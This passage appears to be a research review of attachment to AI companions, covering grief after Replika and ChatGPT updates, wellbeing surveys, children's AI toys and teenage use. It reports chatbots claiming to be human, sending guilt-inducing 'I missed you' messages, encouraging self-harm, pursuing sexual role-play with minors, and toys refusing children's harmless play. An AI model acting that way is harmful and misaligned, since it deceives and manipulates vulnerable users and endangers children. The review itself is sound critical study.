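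Joan may be pretending or deceiving herself. Suppose she finds out that the app sends "I missed you" to every customer who stays away for three days. If she feels betrayed, she probably took the message as at least partly true, since someone who has enjoyed a love scene is not usually hurt to learn that the novelist wrote it to meet a deadline. If she laughs and carries on, she was probably pretending. But she might also be irritated just because the discovery spoils the game, so her reaction would not prove which she was doing.

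Even pure pretence can do harm. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, conclude that fictionalism gives some insight into how people deal with chatbots but does not resolve ethical concerns such as dependency and exploitation. Voinea and colleagues, themselves fictionalists, cite the reported rise in suicides among young men after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, although the book was openly a novel.

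### When pretence is harmless

A child's play with an imaginary companion is the obvious model of harmless pretence, because the child knows that the friend is pretend, shapes the story and can stop at will. The table shows how these conditions apply to a novel reader and a user like Joan.

| Condition | Child with an invisible friend | Novel reader | User of an AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts | Nearly always | Yes | Usually, though the design can make them easy to forget |
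| Shapes the story | Yes, even if the friend seems to disobey | No | In part, since the model and the company supply the rest |
| Can stop at will | Yes | Yes, and the book ends | In principle, but the story has no end and the character may object |

Novel readers have no control over the story and usually come to no harm, so control can't be essential to every kind of pretence. It matters more with an AI companion because the story is about the user's own life, and because whoever controls the companion can change it along the way. Goethe could not rewrite *Werther* to keep one reader from putting it down, whereas AI companies, as Voinea and colleagues point out, can monitor conversations and alter their characters at any time. They conclude that companies bear more responsibility for harm than novelists do, even though companies can't predict every sentence their characters will say.

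Users do keep some control. The historian Timothy Burke, in *AI Uses (VII)*, asked Google's Gemini to play Captain Bligh and got a cartoon pirate, which became a passable Bligh after several rounds of correction. Burke compares this to the way a child trains a playmate, and describes the chatbot as an imaginary friend that does the imagining for the user. But the user's control is limited. Leo, the ChatGPT boyfriend, acquired two other lovers during the story. The idea drew on sexual fantasies that the woman who created him had shared with the chatbot, but the chatbot supplied the lovers. When a company's model writes the character's words, the user is not the sole author, so the condition about shaping the story always fails to some degree.

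Whether the other two conditions fail depends on the chatbot's design. Voinea and colleagues call companion chatbots a "leaky" fiction because little separates the story from ordinary life. A novel has chapters and a game has loading screens, but a companion's messages arrive in a window that looks like a conversation with a friend. The character can refer to what the user said last month and to today's news. Most adults can probably still keep the facts in mind, but Voinea and colleagues expect more trouble for children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment.

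Stopping is the condition a company can most easily undermine without saying anything untrue about what the product is. Voinea and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says, "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday." This appeals to the ordinary rule that people should not neglect those who care about them, and it probably brings users back more often. Joan's apology looks different if her companion has been sending her messages like this. A child's invisible friend may also sulk at being left out, but the child invented the sulk and can end it. Joan can close the app at any time, but doing so means ignoring a friend's complaint. She may feel pressure to respond even if she knows the friend is fictional, just as the film viewer feels afraid of the snakes.

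### An accepted fiction and a false claim

The words "I missed you" can be part of a game, but not everything a companion says is. Mallory notes that people often use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who reports that Siri says the film starts at eight is relying on a fictional speaker for a real fact, and will be annoyed if the time is wrong. Companion users do this constantly. In one conversation, a character may describe a dream it had, which the user is meant to imagine, and recommend a dose of painkillers, which the user may actually take.

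A statement belongs to the fiction if the user has agreed to imagine it and does not rely on it outside the story. It is a false claim if it leads the user to believe something untrue about the world, including what the system is. An actor who says "I'm a doctor" on stage deceives nobody, but has to step out of the part if someone in the audience collapses and another person asks for a doctor. The same sentence can also be either fiction or a false claim when a chatbot says it. If Joan is writing a romance in which her companion is a sailor, "I'm a real man" is a line in the story. If she stops and sincerely asks whether a person is typing, that answer deceives her, and some chatbots have given it.

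This means the system has to detect when a user has stopped playing, which can be hard to do from text. A standing notice is of limited help. Character.AI displays a warning that "everything Characters say is made up", which makes clear what kind of product users have opened. But many of the characters' statements are true, so users learn to ignore the warning when they want information. Users also can't tell from the warning whether a particular answer was sincere.

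Advertising is easier to judge, because it comes from the company and people see it before they start pretending. Replika has called itself "the AI companion who cares". Sparrow objects to marketing that presents products as caring and emotionally invested when, in his view, they can't feel anything. If he is right, the slogan is a false claim. The same words from Joan's companion may not be, because she may have agreed to pretend that it cares about her. She never agreed to pretend that the company's description of its product was true.

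## Surveys, interviews and records of adults attached to AI companions

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed thousands of users of AI companions and read tens of thousands of their posts. Most of these people already had a companion when the researchers found them, usually through Reddit or a paid survey site. These studies are good evidence of what attached users feel and do, but much weaker evidence of why.

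De Freitas organises the evidence by the four markers of attachment: closeness, distress at loss, comfort and a secure base. The data are much better for some markers than for others.

### How close users feel

Staying close to a companion on a phone takes little effort. In an interview study that De Freitas cites, 14 Replika users talked to the app every day, for a few minutes to several hours. Some left it open while they worked, and others chatted at lunch or before bed. These habits are only weak evidence of attachment, since people also check the weather every day without being attached to the app they use.

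Ratings of closeness are more informative. De Freitas and three colleagues asked Replika users how close they felt to their companion and to other people and things in their lives, from strangers and colleagues to favourite brands. Users rated the companion as closer than every human relationship except a close family member. ChatGPT users who were asked similar questions rated ChatGPT below all the human relationships. The Replika survey covered active users, and people who had found the app dull had presumably already left.

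Manoli and colleagues studied heavy users of both products and found people forming deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience. They call this tension "bounded personhood". Sara Megan Kay, who writes a blog called "My Husband, the Replika", made the same point in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). "We're lonely, not stupid," she said. Research on imaginary companions would predict this combination of attachment and disbelief, although people who agree to interviews about their AI companions may have thought more than most users about whether the chatbot is like a person.

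### When the companion changes

Distress at loss is the best-documented marker of attachment, because companies have twice changed a popular chatbot for nearly all its users at once. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had announced in advance. Many users found the new model colder.

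De Freitas and the same colleagues treated both events as natural experiments in "Mourning the loss of AI companions" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). According to Boles's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post by tone and main emotion, and recorded whether it mentioned loss or mental health.

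| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The company removed erotic roleplay | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mention mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about loss also increased. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger among Replika users, which makes sense if people grieve more for a product they have used as a partner. On both forums, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write about poor mental health and to want the old version back. That fits the prediction from research on television viewers that a stronger bond means a more painful loss. But the posts are the only record of the bond, and grieving users have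 more reason to mention how much the chatbot meant to them.

The timing of the updates makes it hard to argue that unhappy people just happened to be posting that month, but the mix of people posting may still have changed. Contented users have little to say after an update, while angry ones may post repeatedly, so the share of negative posts can rise faster than the share of unhappy users. Mentions of words like "depressed" are also not diagnoses, as De Freitas told Boles.

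Some of the anger may also have been ordinary annoyance, since Replika's subscribers had lost something they were paying for. To separate grief from annoyance, the researchers asked active Replika users how disappointed they would be, and how much they would mourn, if they lost their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the others. They expected to mourn a pet most, followed by the companion.

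These are forecasts, and people may be wrong about how they would feel. They are still more informative than the Reddit posts in one respect, because the same person rated both the companion and the car. Cohen's television viewers, asked a similar question, expected hardly any distress. The studies used different scales, so we can't calculate the size of the gap, but ranking a companion just below a pet implies much more distress than Cohen's viewers expected.

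None of this tests the other half of that prediction, that people high in attachment anxiety will suffer most, because the Reddit data include no measure of attachment anxiety.

### Whether it is still the same companion

In both episodes the app still worked and users kept their accounts, but people were upset because the character felt like a different one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user who wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5." Another user asked the new model about the change and was told that it was not the same.

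*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users grieve after an update only if they conclude that the original companion has gone. They recognise a companion by certain features, such as its tone or the way it refers to shared memories. They can tolerate a change in one of these, but may decide the companion has gone when several change at once. This is still a hypothesis, but it can be tested, because it predicts that a company could change a great deal about a model without causing grief if it left the most recognisable features alone.

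Many users try to prevent the loss. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people writing detailed instructions to restore a companion's behaviour after an update, or moving the companion to another company's model. It draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. Participants in a study cited by *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) did the same and then wondered whether the companion they had moved was still the same one.

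After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, thousands of people joined a campaign under the hashtag #Keep4o. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of their posts, and The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* compares the users' reactions to grief for a dead friend. The posts show how users expressed this grief, but they can't be used to estimate how common it was, because the hashtag attracted only people who wanted the model saved. OpenAI restored the model and later scheduled its final shutdown for February 2026.

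Shutting a companion down completely has similar effects. Scientific American describes research by Jaime Banks on the closure of the Soulmate app, whose users grieved even though they knew their companions were not people. In China, a rule against AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect in July 2026. The rule was meant to protect users, but it distressed some of them, at least in the short term. In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), some who lost companions said they felt an "emotional void".

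Companies could probably soften these endings. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) distinguishes removing a feature, as Replika did, from removing a whole character and from restricting what users may talk about. Users might need a different kind of warning for each. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), no platform has yet deliberately designed a way for a relationship with a companion to end.

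### Comfort, and what comes after it

Users often report that their companions comfort them. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom (3%) said without being asked that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. 90% of the students surveyed were lonely, compared with 53% of students in general, so many of them were already struggling when they started using Replika.

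A survey like this cannot show what would have happened without the app. Some of the 30 might have phoned a friend or a helpline, and others might have had nobody. Their accounts still deserve some weight, because they mentioned suicide unprompted in answer to an open question. The comfort these apps give is also unreliable. Scientific American reports that an early version of Replika told a user who asked about self-harm to go ahead. Comfort is the one marker with better evidence than surveys, because researchers have also measured relief from loneliness in randomised experiments.

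The evidence that companions serve as a secure base, making users more confident in the rest of their lives, is the weakest of the four. It comes mainly from a few short studies in which users of a wellbeing app felt more connected to their university, or people said that talking to a companion had improved how they dealt with others. These studies rarely compare the companion with another source of support, such as six weeks in a running club, which might have made students feel just as connected.

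Surveys of established users could show whether people do more in the rest of their lives after forming a bond with an AI companion. The survey that comes closest to measuring this found that the most engaged users spent less time with other people.

### Bonds that nobody planned

Many adults who become attached to AI companions started using chatbots for something else. Vera, a 44-year-old from Massachusetts, began using them in 2023 to count the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she and a customised version of Anthropic's Claude, which she calls Teddy, had declared their love for each other. She says in Tait (2026), *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, that she "didn't go in to set up an AI companion" and that "it just kind of happened."

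Cases like hers are not rare among regular users. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users used it for social and emotional company, while about a tenth of Replika users wanted help with practical problems. In their own study, the same qualities attracted people to both products, both humanlike ones, such as emotional warmth, and non-humanlike ones, such as constant availability and unlimited patience.

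The 2025 survey *The Rise of AI Companions* found a similar pattern among 1,131 users of Character.AI, a platform built for role-play. Nearly half (46.8%) of those who gave a reason other than companionship for using it still described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "partner". The researchers also read summaries of 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 users, and found emotional support in 80% of them and romantic role-play in 68%.

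Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships or personal reflection, according to an analysis of 1.1 million conversations cited by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. A 2025 OpenAI study of emotional use by Jason Phang and colleagues suggests that those messages are unevenly spread across users. Software scanned more than three million conversations for emotional cues, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those cues. An average across all users is therefore a poor guide to the people who are most attached.

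Hwang and colleagues had users of AI companions chat weekly with a plain chatbot, and the results suggest that a bond can form quickly. At first the participants rated the plain chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but the ratings began to converge from the third week. How participants saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw the plain chatbot. Users seem to carry a way of relating from one chatbot to the next, much as children who had imaginary companions also pretended readily about real friends. The study can't show whether newcomers would bond with a chatbot as fast, because all the participants were experienced users and about a quarter of those who started dropped out.

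The longest record is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which followed Character.AI users for about a year. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using chatbots by the second. Among the 331 who carried on, the number who described their chatbot in companionable terms rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots heavily at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had used them for companionship at the start.

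These results are relevant to the prediction that a bond will fade when it is no longer needed. A quarter of the users left within a year, and those who had come for companionship were neither more nor less likely to stay than the others. Most of those who stayed kept or deepened the bond. The survey had no question about whether they stayed because they still needed it or because the product is designed to keep them.

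### Wellbeing and the direction of cause

People who use chatbots mainly for company tend to be less happy than other users. In the 2025 survey, they scored about half a point lower on a measure of wellbeing that covered life satisfaction, mood, loneliness and belonging. Typical scores were a little under five. The difference was smaller but still clear when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship. It also appeared in the donated chats.

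Users who spent more time with chatbots and felt more connected to them reported higher wellbeing, but this advantage disappeared among those who used them mainly for companionship. The published figures imply that heavy users in this group were about as happy as light users.

People who confided more in chatbots had distinctly lower wellbeing if they used them for companionship, but slightly higher wellbeing if they used them mainly for other reasons. This may be partly because some companionship users who confided a lot were already unhappy before they opened the app. When users disclosed a lot, 61% of the conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One person, remembering foster parents who had called them "bad", asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent".

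People with fewer close friends and relatives were also slightly more likely to use chatbots for company, but single people were, if anything, less likely to than people with partners. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a warning about the study for general readers, claims that confiding in chatbots did the most harm to those with the fewest humans to talk to. The current version of the paper does not support this. It reports good evidence that the link between companionship and wellbeing did not depend on the size of a person's social circle, so companionship seems to have made isolation neither better nor worse.

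A survey that measures everything at once cannot show whether a chatbot changed its users' wellbeing. Companionship with a chatbot might lower wellbeing, unhappy people might seek it out, or something else, such as a divorce, could cause both. Mood can also affect the answers. Someone who fills in a questionnaire on a bad evening may rate their life as worse and their reliance on the chatbot as greater than they would the next morning. The volunteers may also be lonelier than users in general, because satisfied users with busy lives are less likely to join a forum about their companion or answer surveys for small payments.

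Following people over time helps with the first of these problems. Zhang and colleagues accounted for each person's wellbeing at the start and found that those who stayed highly engaged had slightly lower wellbeing at the end of the year. These people also spent less time with others in person, which statistically explained most of the difference. Chatbots may have crowded out friends, but the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so the friends could have drifted away first. The effects are also too small for anyone to notice. Someone well above average in engagement would be expected to lose about a fiftieth of a standard deviation in wellbeing through reduced contact with people.

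The follow-up also seems inconsistent with the first survey, in which heavy users were happier, even though the two drew on the same kind of Character.AI users and probably many of the same individuals. Dropout may explain part of the difference. Only 37% returned for the follow-up, mostly because the others had left the survey site. Those who returned had been less happy and lighter users at the start, so happy, heavy users were the most likely to be missing. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on their having measured whatever made people leave.

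Another 12-month study, of more than 2,000 adults, suggests that loneliness and social chatbot use may each increase the other. Participants used the chatbots more after becoming lonelier and became lonelier after using them more, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), an article on the website of a company that sells its own app. This appears to be the study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn that De Freitas considers among the strongest on whether chatbots displace people. De Freitas notes that it did not compare AI with anything else. It therefore leaves open the possibility that an evening with a chatbot is no more isolating than an evening of television.

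*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who had taken up AI companions with similar users who had not, and compared how each group's writing changed. The companion users began to write more about their feelings and about other people, but also more about loneliness, grief and suicidal thoughts. Matching can only balance what the researchers can see. If someone downloads Replika a week after their mother dies, their posts will contain more grief because of the death, not because of Replika.

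### Light or heavy, added or instead, playful or anxious

Although none of these studies can establish cause, they agree fairly well about which kinds of use are associated with problems. The amount of use is the least informative measure. OpenAI's study found that very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence, but on Character.AI heavy use was associated with higher wellbeing in one survey and lower wellbeing in another. Counting minutes doesn't distinguish an hour a day spent writing adventures with a pirate character from an hour a day spent asking for reassurance.

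Whether the companion adds to other relationships or replaces them matters more. In the year-long study, less time with other people accounted for most of the link between engagement and lower wellbeing. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI companionship I: psychological impacts* cites a survey of almost 3,000 people in which 21% of those with romantic AI companions preferred talking to them over a real person, and 42% of users found them easier to talk to. But people can prefer talking to a chatbot and still spend time with others. It would be better to ask whether they have turned down an invitation so they could stay in with a companion, or have stopped telling a friend things they now tell the companion.

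Of these differences, attachment theory can best measure the last, between playful and anxious use. In 2025 Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio published the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, which adapts the two dimensions psychologists use for human relationships. People high in attachment anxiety towards AI need a lot of emotional reassurance from it and fear that its response will be inadequate. People high in avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness to it. Someone low on both can enjoy a companion without worrying about it.

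The scale could distinguish between two users who log the same hours, but its scores can be hard to interpret. A user who fears an inadequate response may be insecure or may simply have good judgement, since chatbots do give inadequate responses. Companies can also make a secure user anxious. In human relationships, anxiety tends to develop when support comes and goes unpredictably, and De Freitas suggests that abrupt updates may have the same effect. An anxious score after February 2023 might therefore reflect Replika's changes as much as the user's own insecurity.

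Other measures mix attachment with dependence. Hwang and colleagues asked about signs that psychologists borrow from addiction research, including withdrawal (unpleasant feelings when an activity stops). But distress at separation is also a marker of ordinary attachment, as when a widow misses her husband. A Replika user who would mourn the companion is dependent on it only if the use is also harmful and hard to reduce.

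Researchers have studied playful use less. The Character.AI survey comes closest, because it treats people who came mainly for entertainment as a separate group. More than half of them also described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "emotional support", and most of those who donated chats had explored romance with it. People who used such terms had lower wellbeing than those who did not, but the gap was smaller than for people who said they had come for company. This is roughly what one would expect if some of them were lonely and others were enjoying a story. Asking users whether they think of the romance as a game would have helped to tell them apart, but nobody seems to have done so.

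## Studies of children and teenagers with chatbots and talking toys

Children give their toys names and personalities, and usually supply their voices too. A toy that runs on a language model produces its own words, so the child has to ask what it likes or whether it is cross, instead of deciding. Companies already advertise such toys as companions for children as young as three, and many teenagers use the same chatbots that adults do.

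### From screen characters to voice assistants

Children grew fond of scripted characters long before toys could hold a conversation. In 2014 Bond and Calvert surveyed parents of children aged eight and under about each child's favourite media character. They found three groups of answers that tended to go together: attachment to the character, personification (how far the child treats the character as a person) and social realism (how real the character seems to the child). A follow-up, *Measuring Young Children's Parasocial Relationships* (Aguiar, Richards and colleagues, 2017), also found three groups, but attachment and personification had merged into one and humanlike needs formed another. The link between attachment and personification in parents' answers fits the prediction that people feel closer to things they see as having a mind.

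Children's bonds with a character were stronger when they played with toy versions of it, saw it often, interacted with it and had parents who encouraged the relationship. An AI toy meets most of these conditions, because the toy is the character, it is in the home and children can talk with it. Some parents may also encourage the bond. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital found that parents of children who showed signs of a bond with a voice assistant thought more highly of voice assistants as learning aids.

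*Recently Completed Surveys*, from the Children's Digital Media Center, reports that attachment, personification and social realism also appeared in parents' accounts of 58 children aged 3 to 10 who had a voice assistant such as Alexa at home. The sample is small for this kind of analysis, and parents who hear a child say goodnight to Alexa may not know what the child thinks Alexa is. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, and other researchers reject the word "parasocial" for such bonds because Alexa answers. But the similar pattern suggests that children's attachment to a machine that answers them can be much like their attachment to a cartoon character.

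### What children think a talking machine is

Nearly all the children with invisible friends in Taylor and Mottweiler's interviews knew the friend was pretend. Children seem less certain about machines that talk. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes a study of more than 120 children aged 4 to 11, who credited Alexa with more humanlike thoughts and emotions than a Roomba robot vacuum. In another study it cites, children aged 3 to 8 did not consistently distinguish AI minds from human ones. Yet children aged 5 to 12 in other research saw generative AI more as a tool for producing content than as something capable of human emotions. These age ranges overlap, so age alone can't explain the difference. Children probably also respond differently to a device that chats in a friendly voice than to a program that makes pictures or stories on request.

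These findings don't show that children think Alexa is alive. A child can believe that a machine has thoughts and still know that it came from a shop. A chatbot is also harder to classify than an invisible friend, because children who invent a friend know that nobody is there, but a talking toy is a real object that answers their questions. No published study appears to have asked the same children about both invisible friends and talking machines.

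Children can also see a chatbot or toy as a machine and as something with a mind at the same time. The systematic review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* counted eight studies in which children knew they were talking to a machine but set this aside to play, and 12 in which they explained technical faults by giving the machine human states of mind. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) observed eight children aged 6 to 11 with three AI toys from the company Curio. One girl moved between the two views in a single episode, when a toy called Grem failed to continue a story. She shook it and asked, "Are you awake now?" After more failures, she concluded that "this thing does not work".

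According to the review, only children from about the age of seven understood disclaimers about a chatbot's limits. A notice on a toy for three-year-olds will therefore mainly inform their parents.

### Finding out about a character or making one up

The children with the Curio toys began by asking for names, birthdays and favourite colours. One boy said, "We know three things about it," and a girl corrected him because they also knew it had never heard of Taylor Swift. When a toy said it couldn't draw, the boy wrote this down. The children were collecting facts, as they might about a new classmate, whereas a child makes up the facts about an invisible friend.

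*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) let children decide some of a chatbot's character, as they do with an imaginary companion. At a summer school in the southeastern United States, 76 children aged 7 to 9 each chose a familiar toy and described its job, its personality and what it must never do. Software turned each description into a chatbot, which the child talked to on a school computer beside a photograph of the toy. Most children wanted a kind, friendly or happy character, and few mentioned intelligence. The most common rule was that the toy must not be rude or mean.

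Of the 68 children whose chats the researchers analysed, 27 kept inventing details about the toy as they talked, telling it, for example, its full name or who its sister was. Some later checked whether it remembered. About a third also asked about the relationship, with questions like "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?", and relied on the toy's software for the answer.

The researchers found 58 episodes in which a chatbot toy failed to do what a child expected. In 36 of these, the toy had forgotten or contradicted something about its character or what the child had told it. The children nearly always corrected it. One said, "Your name is Will," and later asked the toy its name to check whether the correction had worked. Children went back and changed the settings only three times.

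These children acted as authors, expecting the character to stay as they had written it. The workshop encouraged some of this, since the teachers taught the children to test their toys and deliberately introduced some factual errors one day. The toys also ran on a small language model, which probably retained less than a larger one would. But the study shows that a child can remain a character's author even when the character generates its own speech, at least by age seven and with software that allows it. Most AI toys on sale come with a ready-made character.

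### Whether the toy can play along

Pretend play requires a playmate to accept things that aren't true. Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children at London children's centres with Gabbo, another of the Curio toys. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it answered, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject, according to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. *A super-duper awesome pet*, which appears to cover the same sessions, adds that children wanted to bring other people into the game and that the toy handled this badly too.

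The toy also responded poorly to feelings. Children hugged and kissed it, but when a five-year-old declared their love for it, it answered with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said, "I'm sad," it misheard and cheerfully suggested keeping the fun going. Emily Goodacre, one of the Cambridge researchers, cautions that the children's affection may have been part of their imaginative play. If so, the toy was also failing at pretence when it responded to that affection.

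Language models can play along with children better than the toys in London did. In the workshop run by Xiao and colleagues, a child asked a toy Lamborghini what would happen if something fell on its windscreen, and it said that it would have trouble seeing the road. Another child's toy shark said it was at work in the restaurant from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, but when the child asked for a burger, it told a joke about one, whereas a human playmate would have pretended to hand one over. Developers could probably train toys to accept more of a child's premises, so the failures in London are weak evidence about how later toys will behave.

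Letting a child lead takes more than following the child's story. When children told the Curio toys to "get mad", or proposed putting one in time-out, the toys declined and said they were there to chat and have fun. The toys also ended a conversation only on the command "go to sleep". A boy who tried "Go to bed" and several other versions complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". He and a friend then told it, "Stop. You're arrested," which could have been part of a game of police, but the toy carried on talking. The boys eventually chose a joke from the activities it was offering.

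A child can make an invisible friend stop disobeying when it is no longer fun. The company that makes the Curio toys had decided what the character would and wouldn't do, and the children adapted. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes a milder case, in which an AI toy running out of battery told a five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began searching the house.

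### What parents want from AI in pretend play

Parents in another study also thought that the child should be in charge. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, September 2026) reports how 10 American parents responded to a description of a pretend-play chatbot and two storyboards. Several wanted the chatbot to encourage their children's imagination without taking over. One valued boredom because bored children have to think up their own worlds. The researchers conclude that an AI playmate should offer brief prompts, since a child who gets a complete story at every pause has less reason to imagine what comes next.

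Some of the parents thought such a chatbot might let shy or autistic children practise conversation at their own pace. Seven imagined it taking some of the burden off parents, and three admitted that playing pretend with small children could be mentally exhausting. But nine feared that it would weaken their children's relationships with people, especially if a child grew attached to it. Half opposed their children using AI at all.

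One parent worried that children might not outgrow an attachment to something so humanlike, saying, "With stuffies and dolls, you do naturally grow out of it." If this parent is right, these bonds may not fade as bonds with imaginary companions usually do.

Another parent objected that "you're never gonna have a conflict with your AI robot". The children with the Curio toys often did have conflicts with them, mostly over getting the toy to listen. Two children who quarrel over a red crayon learn something different, because each has to consider what the other wants. The parent who had compared the chatbot with dolls suggested building in "healthy disagreements" so that children could practise.

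All of these opinions were about a product that no child had used. Nine of the 10 parents had a graduate or professional degree and seven had household incomes of at least $150,000, so the study is better evidence of parents' reasons than of how common those reasons are.

### How many teenagers use AI companions

In 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that roughly three quarters had used an AI companion (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025, *I am here for you*). About a third of these teenagers used AI companions for social relationships. Similar shares preferred to discuss personal problems with AI, or found talking to it at least as satisfying as talking to people.

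The larger figure includes any teenager who had ever tried an AI companion, and it counts general chatbots such as ChatGPT if the teenager used them to talk about their day. It isn't directly comparable with the 4% of adults who told the Pew Research Center they use chatbots for companionship. The figure of about a third comes closer to measuring companionship, but it doesn't show how often these teenagers talked to an AI companion or how much they cared about it.

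Kim and colleagues recruited 284 children aged 11 to 15 through their parents and found that 58% had used a companion app such as Character.AI, Replika or Chai. The share is probably lower in the age group as a whole, because the parents came from an online research panel and nearly all of them used chatbots themselves.

### A friend-like chatbot and a candid one

Kim and colleagues used the same sample to test whether a chatbot's way of talking affects how young people see it. Each child and one parent read two short conversations in which a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot talks like a friend, saying that it cares, is proud of the pupil and is "always here to listen". In the other, it gives similar advice but points out that AI has no feelings and speaks in general terms about what many students experience. The researchers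 matched the conversations for length and showed them in random order.

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents (253) | Parents (264) |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like | 67% | 53% |
| Open about its limits | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally | 19% | 18% |

The table leaves out people who were unsure or wanted neither, including 31 adolescents. Parents were twice as likely as their children to choose the candid chatbot, but most parents also preferred the friendly one.

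The adolescents rated the friend-like chatbot as more humanlike than the other one (4.0 against 3.3 out of 5), more trustworthy (4.0 against 3.6) and emotionally closer (3.6 against 2.8). This supports the prediction that humanlike features make people see more of a mind in a chatbot and feel closer to it. Kim and colleagues also report that the two chatbots seemed equally helpful, but this is doubtful. The friend-like chatbot scored 4.3 for helpfulness and the other 3.9, a gap about as large as the one for trust, although only the difference in trust was statistically significant.

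Adolescents who chose the friend-like chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who chose the candid one. They also had poorer peer relationships than adolescents who liked both equally. Depressive symptoms did not differ reliably. Kim and colleagues conclude that a friend-like style appeals especially to vulnerable adolescents.

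The scores support a more modest conclusion, that much of the difference in anxiety comes from a small group of unusually calm adolescents. On a scale where the average young person scores 50 for anxiety, the two thirds of the sample who preferred the friend-like chatbot averaged 51, so most of them were not especially troubled. The roughly 35 who preferred the candid chatbot averaged 45.

The experiment also can't show which part of the friend-like style mattered, because the candid chatbot was stiff as well as honest about having no feelings. At one point it referred to itself as "it". A third conversation, with a chatbot that was warm but didn't claim to care, would have shown whether adolescents wanted warmth or wanted the chatbot to have feelings. Such a chatbot could tell the pupil that it sounds like a horrible day and suggest talking to a friend or teacher. The adolescents also only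 read about somebody else's problem, so the study measured first impressions and not reliance.

### Teenagers who write about relying on chatbots

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (September 2026), Namvarpour and colleagues looked for evidence of reliance in 3,930 Reddit posts that software had identified as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. Nobody checked the writers' ages. The researchers also selected posts by searching for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts can illustrate problems but not show how common they are.

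Some of the posts describe benefits. One writer tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the courage to confess to a crush. Role-play helped some writers express panic or painful memories they found hard to describe directly. This resembles the way some younger children use imaginary companions to get through difficult events.

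Other writers had lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and stopped seeing people. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, although the writer knew the chatbot wasn't real. This supports the prediction that users can have strong feelings about a companion without being mistaken about what it is. It also shows that they can feel obliged to a companion even when they know it isn't real.

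A few accounts suggest that the story can carry over into ordinary life. One writer sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in a chat or offline, and others felt that their personalities were becoming more like those of the characters they played. Research on imaginary companions does little to predict these effects, perhaps because it has mostly studied much younger children. But adolescents also try on personalities without chatbots, and we can't tell from the posts how these writers would have changed if they hadn't used one.

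The posts also show that some users had little control over the story. One writer set up a character as a parent, but it kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told a character that they were underage, and the sexual advances continued. An imaginary companion can be bossy or frightening, but it can't introduce adult sexual material that the child has never come across.

### Which claims about social development rest on data

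The observations of AI toys support the narrow claim that particular toys misunderstood young children and were poor at pretend play. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports another narrow claim, that a friendly manner makes a chatbot seem closer and more humanlike to adolescents. The broader claim that AI companions will leave children worse at friendship, empathy or handling conflict rests on expert judgement.

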